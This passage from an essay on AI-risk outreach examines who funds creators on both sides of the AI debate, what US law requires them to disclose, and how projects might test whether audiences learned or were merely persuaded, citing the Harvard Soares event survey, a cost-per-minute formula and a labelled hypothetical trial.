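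The Center for AI Safety has also worked with creators. Before starting Frame, its founder ran campaigns with the Center and other groups, and one of these campaigns reached more than 2.5 million views through five creators. The Center followed with its three creator initiatives in October 2026. The creators who lead Team Human have publicly endorsed its demand, so their viewers know where they stand. Viewers still need to know whether the Center pays those creators and whether it can change what they say.

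### Build American AI and Urban Legend

The AI industry's supporters pay creators as well. Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) that the group would run advertisements supporting federal rather than state AI rules, and that it doesn't have to disclose its donors.

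In the spring of 2026, a marketing agency offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video with Build American AI's message about China. Taylor Lorenz reported this in WIRED after the agency invited her to take part. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes the article at length. The paid-creator campaign started with left-leaning women who post about family life. Two of them labeled their posts as advertisements but didn't name the advertiser.

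The campaign also gave creators sample lines, one of which began "I just learned that China is trying really hard" to beat the United States. A creator who posted that line would be describing a discovery that the funder had written for her. Even if the claim about China were true, the post would mislead followers into thinking that someone like them had looked into the matter and become worried. ControlAI had at least as much control over the content of the Rational Animations script it worked on, but it didn't have anyone present a made-up experience as their own.

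The headline of the press release calls the network OpenAI-funded. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, written for Transformer, Hashim and Irwin (2026) trace the super PAC Leading the Future's initial funding of more than $100 million to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A donation from Brockman is not the same as a donation from OpenAI. Hashim and Irwin also report that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, while committees on the safety side became a major source of money.

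In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had likely been paid to share articles about AI, most of them favourable to the industry. Their links passed through a tracking address that Model Republic connects to Urban Legend, a marketing firm. Under the firm's terms, as archived in 2023, creators earn a fee for each click, sign-up or donation they bring in. The investigation found at least two dozen AI campaigns, and most of the posts gave no sign of being paid for. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI.

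The evidence that these influencers were paid is fairly strong, since one who had shared over 100 of the links also invited followers to sign up and become "a paid influencer". The evidence about who commissioned each campaign is weaker, because Urban Legend works for clients with conflicting aims and three of the articles it promoted urged caution about AI. Model Republic reports "connections" to several groups and companies, but these do not establish that any of them commissioned a campaign.

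Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, also has a side in this dispute. It is a watchdog group that scrutinises AI companies, and one of the Frame fellows was due to make videos for it. Readers don't have to trust the publisher's findings, because Model Republic published its data and they can check the links themselves. Its choice of whom to investigate matters more, because watchdogs have searched thoroughly for hidden payments from the industry, and nobody seems to have searched as hard for unlabelled posts that AI safety groups paid for. The known cases suggest that the safety groups are more open about who pays, but they aren't enough to establish it.

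### When an educator becomes a judge

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has told her YouTube viewers that philanthropists approached her about content on AI risk. Their money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many of the donors to AI safety. Such funders face a problem with her because her audience follows her, and supports her directly, for her judgment of other people's ideas. If a donor with a known opinion about AI paid for a video, viewers could not tell whether her verdict was her own, even if she would have reached the same one without the money.

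In reply, the physics blog 4 gravitons' *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026) distinguishes people who teach what is known from people who find out what is true. Government departments, company foundations and a juice brand have all paid for children's educational programmes on American public television because they wanted children to learn about particular subjects. Hardly anyone minds, since programmes like *Sesame Street* teach what is already known. Journalists and critics need stricter rules because their audiences rely on their judgment. On this view, the offer to Hossenfelder was a mistake, but it would have been normal for a channel that mainly teaches.

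This argument is convincing for settled subjects. A grant for a video on how developers train a language model is much like a grant for a programme on arithmetic. But a video on whether AI will cause human extinction requires judgment, because the presenter has to decide which experts to believe and how much time to give the others. An educator who takes a grant to cover that question is acting as a judge in that video and should follow the stricter rules.

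### Is distrust of AI manufactured?

In November 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House adviser on AI, made the much broader accusation that donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI with "propaganda money" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and concludes that the network is "a top down one" and not a grassroots movement.

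The total depends on what one counts. Roytburg gives Weiss-Blatt's figure as more than $1 billion, and a total of $2.879 billion, taken from her map, also circulates. The map includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, so money for a mathematician who studies how to control AI counts the same as money for a TikTok video. The Future of Life Institute's planned spending on video makers, $1.2 million a year, would be about 0.04% of the $2.879 billion. A New York Post column that Bubbles reposted cites $5.9 billion, from a Bull Moose Project report on the donors around Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health, so a total for its network is a poor estimate of spending on warning the public about AI.

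Weiss-Blatt's point about concentration is stronger than any of these totals. The Future of Life Institute pays video makers and has given money to Tarbell, which pays journalists. Someone who sees the same concern in a video, a newspaper and a charity's report may think three independent sources agree, when one donor helped pay for all three. Each may be accurate, but together they are weaker evidence than they seem. Readers can only allow for this if all three name the donor.

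Sacks's evidence for a change in public opinion is much weaker. He cited figures showing that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index gives the same figures, but also puts Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%. American donors could explain the low US figure only if they had also changed opinion in countries such as the Netherlands. The timing also counts against paid videos as the cause. Most of the creator programmes described here started in 2025 or 2026, but in Pew's surveys concern about AI hardly rose between June 2025 and June 2026.

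Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a simpler reply, that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and jobs, not the fears the billionaires pay to spread. He also argued that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and sees enormous potential in AI.

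The donors' investments deserve more attention than Sacks's theory. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, and the industry's super PACs say the rules AI safety groups want would favour that company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees a real risk that many advocates are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. If he is right, the money may make some explainers too gentle about AI companies, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks claims.

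Sacks is also part of the contest and has since launched an AI super PAC. Model Republic found that some of the Urban Legend campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to a group linked to him. Merve Hickok, who heads the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, blames the money on both sides for polarising the field and distracting policymakers from civil rights.

### What US law makes creators disclose

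US law treats a paid post about a product more strictly than a paid post about a policy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive commercial practices, and its Endorsement Guides explain how this applies to creators. A creator paid to recommend a product must clearly disclose the connection to the advertiser if the audience wouldn't expect it and might care about it. Free goods and other benefits count as payment. The advertiser and its agency can also be liable.

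The guides define a product to include a company or a whole industry. A mother who accepts money to tell her followers that AI keeps her family organised is arguably advertising the AI industry, so the guides may apply to her. If she says only that America must stay ahead of China, her statement is political and rules about commercial advertising do not cover it. The posts Lorenz found made both kinds of claim. The FTC's authority over nonprofits is also limited, mostly to those that serve their members' financial interests. It probably does not cover a nonprofit such as ControlAI that pays for a video about extinction, although YouTube's own rules require creators to declare paid sponsorship.

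Even where the guides apply, a plain "ad" label works best for ordinary products such as running shoes, because viewers can usually guess that the company selling them paid for the video. When the label appears on a video about China, viewers can't tell whether a chip maker, a super PAC or the government paid.

Election law fills little of this gap. Federal rules require some online political advertisements to carry a notice of who paid for them, mainly those that come from political committees or urge people to vote for or against a candidate. A nonprofit's post about beating China that mentions no candidate would normally need no notice. In 2006 the Federal Election Commission also declined to make bloggers disclose payments from campaigns, partly because campaigns already report their spending, though those reports may name only the marketing agency and not the blogger. California and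 Texas go further by requiring some creators to disclose payments for political posts, but those laws centre on elections, not on opinions about technology.

Under broadcasting law, a radio station that is paid to air a message has to announce that the message is paid for and who paid, but nobody has to do this for the same message on TikTok.

No federal rule requires people to explain a political opinion that nobody paid them to post, and few disclosure rules apply to general grants. If an AI company supports a creator's channel and the creator later recommends that company's chatbot, the creator should disclose the grant because it is a connection to the product's seller. But if a foundation supports the channel and the creator makes a video about extinction, there is no product involved and usually no duty to mention the foundation. Tax filings provide only limited information about this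 funding. US charities have to name the organisations to which they give more than $5,000, but public charities generally report grants to individuals only as totals, and the filings often appear more than a year after the grants are paid.

### What a project should publish

Since the law requires so little, a project that wants readers' trust has to set its own standard, and publishing grant details is a good place to start. Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) lists the amount of a grant ($250,000), the name of the person leading the work and its purpose, which was to engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media. A viewer who sees a film from that project can find out who paid for it and why. Recipients should publish the same facts, because viewers are more likely to look at a creator's page than at a foundation's.

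Disclosing the amount lets readers judge how much the project depends on the funder. A $10,000 gift is a small part of a newsroom's $5 million budget but may be most of a new channel's income for a year. Giving each large funder's share of the budget is therefore more useful than listing names alphabetically. AISafety.info disclosed the sources of its early fellowship money in a public funding application, but someone reading one of its answers is unlikely to find the disclosure there.

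Projects most often leave out the conditions attached to their funding, though readers learn more from these than from the funder's name. A disclosure for a sponsored video could be short: "A group that wants a ban on superintelligent AI paid for this video. It chose the topic and commented on two drafts. We had the final say." The presenter can say that in about ten seconds. The description below the video can add the group's name, the sum, and any quota or hope of further work. A creator with a general grant should disclose the funding in the same way whenever a video covers the funder's subject, even if the funder never saw the script.

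Projects should also name the person who approves the text. If that person works for the funder, a promise of independence means little. If the funder can comment but not veto, the project can keep the comments and publish the important ones, as the IPCC does with reviewers' comments on its reports.

Corrections test whether these arrangements work. Readers of the forum post about the Rational Animations video noticed that the video showed a mathematical theorem that doesn't support the claim it accompanied about AI's future abilities. They also noticed that the video said the founders of every top AI company had warned about extinction, although nobody could point to such a warning from the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese company. A member of the team accepted the second criticism and, much later, agreed that the first was broadly right, though the script's main author did not agree.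 The exchange was honest, but few of the video's viewers will read the comments under a forum post. A project should put corrections where the original audience will see them, with the date and the old wording, even when the mistake helped its funder's case.

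## Testing whether the audience learned or was persuaded

A project can name its funders and correct its mistakes and still leave readers confused about AI risk. It has to ask readers questions to find out whether they are confused, and the right questions depend on whether it wants to inform or persuade them.

### What to measure

A project that informs can test four things:

- Comprehension: Can readers explain why a capable AI system might try to stay switched on?
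- Memory: Can they still explain it a month later?
- Opposing views: Can readers who fear extinction from AI give the best reasons for not fearing it, in words a sceptic would accept? Can sceptics do the reverse?
- Uncertainty: Can readers tell what researchers have measured from what they have only estimated, such as the chance of extinction?

Test questions need answers that people on both sides of the debate accept. "True or false: AI will probably escape human control" tests whether readers agree with the writer rather than whether they understood the argument.

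Few AI projects contact their readers again after a month, but it can be done. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about the assassination of Charlie Kirk. About a month later, these people scored 3.3 points lower than a control group on a 100-point scale of general belief in conspiracies. An explainer project could follow up with its readers in the same way, using a knowledge quiz instead of a belief survey.

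Advocates need to measure support for their policy, how much it matters to people and what people do about it. Ratings alone can make almost any policy look popular. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI to 14,239 people in seven countries. When people had to choose, they picked proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. When they rated each proposal separately, even the less popular features scored above the midpoint of the scale. A campaign that collected only ratings could therefore miss that people preferred its opponents' proposal.

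The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns the public about such risks, measures whether AI comes to mind by asking Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who mention AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a 2026 survey. Each survey had about 300 participants, and the group doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. Because the question prompts people to think about extinction, the answers can't show whether AI matters more to them than everyday concerns such as rent. The answers also can't show whether people understand the danger.

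### Why attention and concern do not show learning

Views and watch time show that a video played, but not what viewers learned from it. Someone can watch an entire video about an AI "murder" and wrongly conclude that a real person died.

Rising concern is not evidence of learning either, because a good explanation can make people less worried. Someone frightened by a headline about blackmail may worry less after learning how artificial the test was. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study that would have missed such a change. The Existential Risk Observatory asked 500 Americans and Dutch people how likely AI was to cause human extinction, before and after showing them articles or videos about AI risk. The researchers counted a higher estimate afterward as greater awareness and a lower one as no effect.

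This method can find an effect where there is none. Suppose 100 people guess at random twice, and 30 guess higher the second time while 30 guess lower. The researchers would report that the article had raised awareness in 30% of readers. The average estimate in the study did rise, from 13.5% to 20.3%, which random guessing would not explain. But without a control group, nobody can say how much of the rise came from asking people about AI and extinction twice.

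Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, skipped the first measurement and asked 100 readers of short explainers whether the text had changed their views. Of these readers, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation. The answer choices included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned", which may have shown readers which answer was expected. Concern and policy support are sensible measures for Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement, but they can't show whether anyone understood the explainers.

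Even researchers who test comprehension may not treat the scores as a finding. Hou and colleagues asked participants nine questions about the articles they had read, but used the scores only to exclude people who got fewer than seven right.

### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience by Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and moderated the event. Soares made his case for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and others. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able to understand human goals. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

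About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both survey responses for 89 of them. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, about half worked outside academia, and 13 were retired. Of the 89, 73 said they had already heard at least a moderate amount about existential risk from AI, including ten who called themselves experts.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look larger than it was, because the median could only move from one range to another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

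The event raised the share of people who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority from 93% to 96%, a net change of only two or three people. It had more effect on how strongly they agreed, raising the share who answered "strongly agree" from 73% to 85%.

People who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
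|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts is based on two people's answers. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when a listener impressed by Soares might have decided they had known little before.

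These people chose to spend an evening on a book about human extinction, and their answers showed more concern about AI than those of other groups. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among machine-learning researchers who answered a similar question, though the researchers' question did not assume that companies would go unimpeded. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed with the statement about a global priority. An ordinary audience might change its mind less because it is less open to the argument, or more because it starts out less concerned.

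Without a control group, Kestin and Soares can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice in a room where the speaker clearly hoped for a high number. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to please him but don't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk had not convinced them, the results from people who answered both surveys overstate its effect. Everyone answered the same evening, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week.

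### Did the audience update its beliefs?

Kestin and Soares interpret the shifts as belief updating, in which people revise their views in response to what they hear. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, with a correlation of 0.29, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of greater clarity.

A one-sided sales pitch could produce the same result. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 people an invented story about whether two schools should merge. Some read arguments for both sides, while others read only the arguments for merging or only those against. According to South Seattle Emerald's *When Do We Have Enough Information to Make a Decision?* (2024), 88% of those who read only the case for merging recommended it, and 77% of those who read only the case against opposed it. People who read both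 sides split about evenly. In *Think Your Opinion Must Be Right?*, Fletcher reports that people with half the information were more confident than those with all of it.

Kestin helped show that people are poor judges of their own learning. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), he and his colleagues randomly assigned physics students to lectures or active classes. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. A later trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, did not find this mismatch, as medical students felt they had learned more in active sessions. So people who feel that something is clear may have learned from it, but that feeling can't replace a test.

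The larger shifts among newcomers don't prove that they learned. The shifts do fit belief updating well, since people who have already weighed an argument have little reason to change their minds when they hear it again. But newcomers are also easier to sway by other means. In an experiment on science funding for *The As-If Machine*, writing personal stories with the AI tool raised support for funding by 0.32 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject, compared with reading an expert's story, and made almost no difference among the rest. The tool was meant to make a risk feel close rather than to teach facts about it.

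The Harvard survey is good evidence that some listeners left more worried than when they arrived. Belief updating is a plausible explanation, but Kestin and Soares didn't ask any questions that could have shown it to be wrong. They could have asked listeners to state the best objection to Soares's argument and say why it did or didn't persuade them. A listener who raised their estimate and could still explain Kestin's point about language models would provide much better evidence of learning than one who only felt surer.

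### Comparing videos by cost

Testing an audience takes time, so funders often rely on viewing figures. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared channels by how much attention each had bought per dollar. Chen works at Manifund, which funds such videos, and Abramovitch helps it choose projects. They used this formula:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

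They divided the result by the cost of the videos, including the creators' unpaid time, and subtracted revenue from the cost. The three weights are mostly matters of judgment:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person counts as 1, and someone with more influence or talent counts for more. Abramovitch suggests that an audience consisting only of the US president might count as a billion.
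- Qf is how well the video conveys an important message. The average video by Rob Miles counts as 1. If one minute of Miles is worth two minutes of another video, the other video counts as 0.5.
- Qm is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from 1 for the ideal message to −1 for its opposite.

Suppose a 12-minute video costs $4,000 and gets 100,000 views, and people watch a third of it on average, for a total of 400,000 minutes. If one evaluator sets the weights at 4, 0.5 and, for Qm, 0.8, the video scores 640,000, or 160 per dollar. Another evaluator who wants AI to develop faster might set Qm at −0.8, giving the video −160 per dollar, even if both agreed that every sentence in it was true. With Qm included, the formula measures how well a video spreads a chosen message, which suits an advocate. A project that informs could use it only by giving the highest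 Qm to a fair account, whatever viewers conclude from it.

Abramovitch estimates that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He compares this with paying people the average world wage to watch videos, which would buy about ten minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube, which would buy about eight. But those two figures are not adjusted for quality, whereas each minute spent on Miles's videos is multiplied by 12 for his audience before the other weights apply.

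Video makers soon challenged the figures in the comments on the forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips on TikTok, calculated that his clips had earned 160 minutes per dollar instead of 18, even at Abramovitch's estimate of their cost. Miles wrote that the estimate overstated his funding and left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that his work was at least 12 times as cost-effective as estimated. Chen replied that the cost was meant to include years of unpaid work, which would explain part of the gap. Still, errors of this size could reorder the whole ranking.

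Trazzi also questioned the high weight given to Miles's audience. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety video makers, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. But Abramovitch found most of these people at Mox in San Francisco and at a local social event, and he accepts that this biased the sample towards people close to AI safety.

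Others doubted that every minute is worth the same. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch for an hour, although the second option has more viewer minutes. Another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's clips came first with 217, while Miles's channel had seven. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act because of a one-minute clip. 80,000 Hours' video team estimates that an hour of watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading its website. Small differences between channels mean little when the estimate for one channel spans a hundredfold range.

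A commenter called lucia raised the most basic objection, that the formula measures how much people consume rather than whether it changes them. Martin Percy, who makes interactive videos, added that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood anything. His own AI workshop asks people at the start and end how important the AI revolution is, and the share who compare it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to 40%. Percy presents this as evidence of better understanding, but like the Harvard survey, it shows only that people changed their answers. A better example is his training video on cardiopulmonary resuscitation. When researchers tested people six months later, those who had used the video did 29% better than those who had attended ordinary training.

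Abramovitch writes that funders really want to buy outcomes such as career changes, protests and letters to the government. Advocates can count these directly. Trazzi reports that a video by the channel Siliconversations, which was entirely about emailing representatives, led to 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one email for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with the much larger channel Rational Animations produced far fewer emails. A project that informs can't count its results this way, because website statistics don't measure learning.

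### An invented trial with 400 readers

A project could run an experiment instead. In this invented example, it randomly assigns 400 people to two groups of 200. One group reads an explainer about whether to pause the training of more powerful AI, and the other reads an article about coral reefs. Everyone then answers ten factual questions about AI and rates their support for a pause from 0 to 100.

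| | Explainer | Coral reefs | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Support for a pause | 58 | 52 | 6 | 1 to 11 |

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in what they knew and believed beforehand. Both groups also answer the same questions on the same day, so the news and the questions themselves can't explain the difference. The project could have got four kinds of result:

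- Knowledge rises and support stays flat. Readers learned something that did not change their average view of a pause. A neutral project should be content with this, though an advocate would be disappointed. The average may also hide readers who moved in opposite directions.
- Knowledge stays flat and support rises. The explainer probably persuaded people without teaching them much, unless the questions missed what they had learned. A project that promised to inform should rewrite it.
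- Both stay flat. The explainer may have failed, or readers may have known most of the answers already.
- Both rise, as in the table. Readers learned something and became more favourable to a pause, but the scores don't show whether the first caused the second.

People can learn something without changing their minds. In *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2025), researchers told 6,114 people what share of experts believe that such life exists. About 84% could identify the figure afterwards, but their own beliefs barely changed.

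A "flat" result also needs careful interpretation. If people's ratings of a pause typically differ by about 25 points, as in this example, a trial of 400 readers would often miss a true effect of five points. An explainer with a million readers could shift policy opinion that much without the project noticing.

A rise in both knowledge and support for a pause is hard to interpret because two very different explainers could produce it. One convinces readers by giving them good reasons for a pause. The other teaches the same facts but adds a frightening story about a child and leaves out the best case against a pause. Checking whether the readers who learned most also became most supportive would not help much, because attentive readers take in more of both the facts and the story. *The As-If Machine* had a similar limitation. It found that people who felt closer to a risk also supported action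 more, but it could not establish that the feeling caused the support because it had not assigned that feeling at random.

The project can separate the effects of the facts and the frightening story by varying them independently. It would give 100 people the facts alone, 100 the story alone, 100 both, and 100 the article about coral reefs. If support rises with the facts whether or not the story is there, the facts are probably causing the increase. If it rises only with the story, the explainer is pressuring people.

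Facts can also mislead if the writer has chosen only those that favour a pause, so the project should then give readers the strongest case on the other side and ask again. If support falls back to 52, the explainer's effect probably depended on what it left out. If it stays near 58, the readers who changed their minds have kept their new view after hearing the objections, which is the result its makers should hope for if they want to inform. When Gehlbach and colleagues showed people the arguments they had missed, many were willing to change their recommendation.

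### Asking people with opposed views whether a text is fair

None of these scores measures whether the explainer describes each side fairly. Writers are poor judges of their own fairness. Kestin and Soares called their conversation two-sided, and Hou and colleagues chose texts about AI that they considered neutral, but neither team reports asking people with opposed views whether they agreed with that assessment.

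A project can ask people with different views on AI risk whether a text represents their positions fairly. Before they read it, the project sorts them by their answers to a few questions. It might recruit 40 who support a pause, 40 who oppose one, and 40 who think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. After reading, each person answers two questions: "Does this text state your own position in a way you would accept?" and "What important reason for your position is missing?"

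Suppose 36 supporters of a pause say yes to the first question, along with 22 opponents and 14 people who worry about distraction. Overall, 60% of readers are satisfied, but the text serves supporters far better than the other two groups. The project should publish the result for each group and revise the text to better serve the least satisfied one. It should test the revision on new readers, because people whose suggestions it adopted may be pleased for that reason alone.

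People with strong opinions often see even balanced coverage as biased against them, so a project shouldn't expect a score of 40 out of 40. For comparison, it can have the same people judge a second text on the subject, such as an encyclopedia article. If opponents of a pause find both texts equally unfair, their own opinions may be part of the reason. If they object only to the project's text, the writers should look at what the second text does better.

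Readers can judge whether a text states their position fairly, but not how much space that position deserves, so a project still needs its rule on due weight to decide that.
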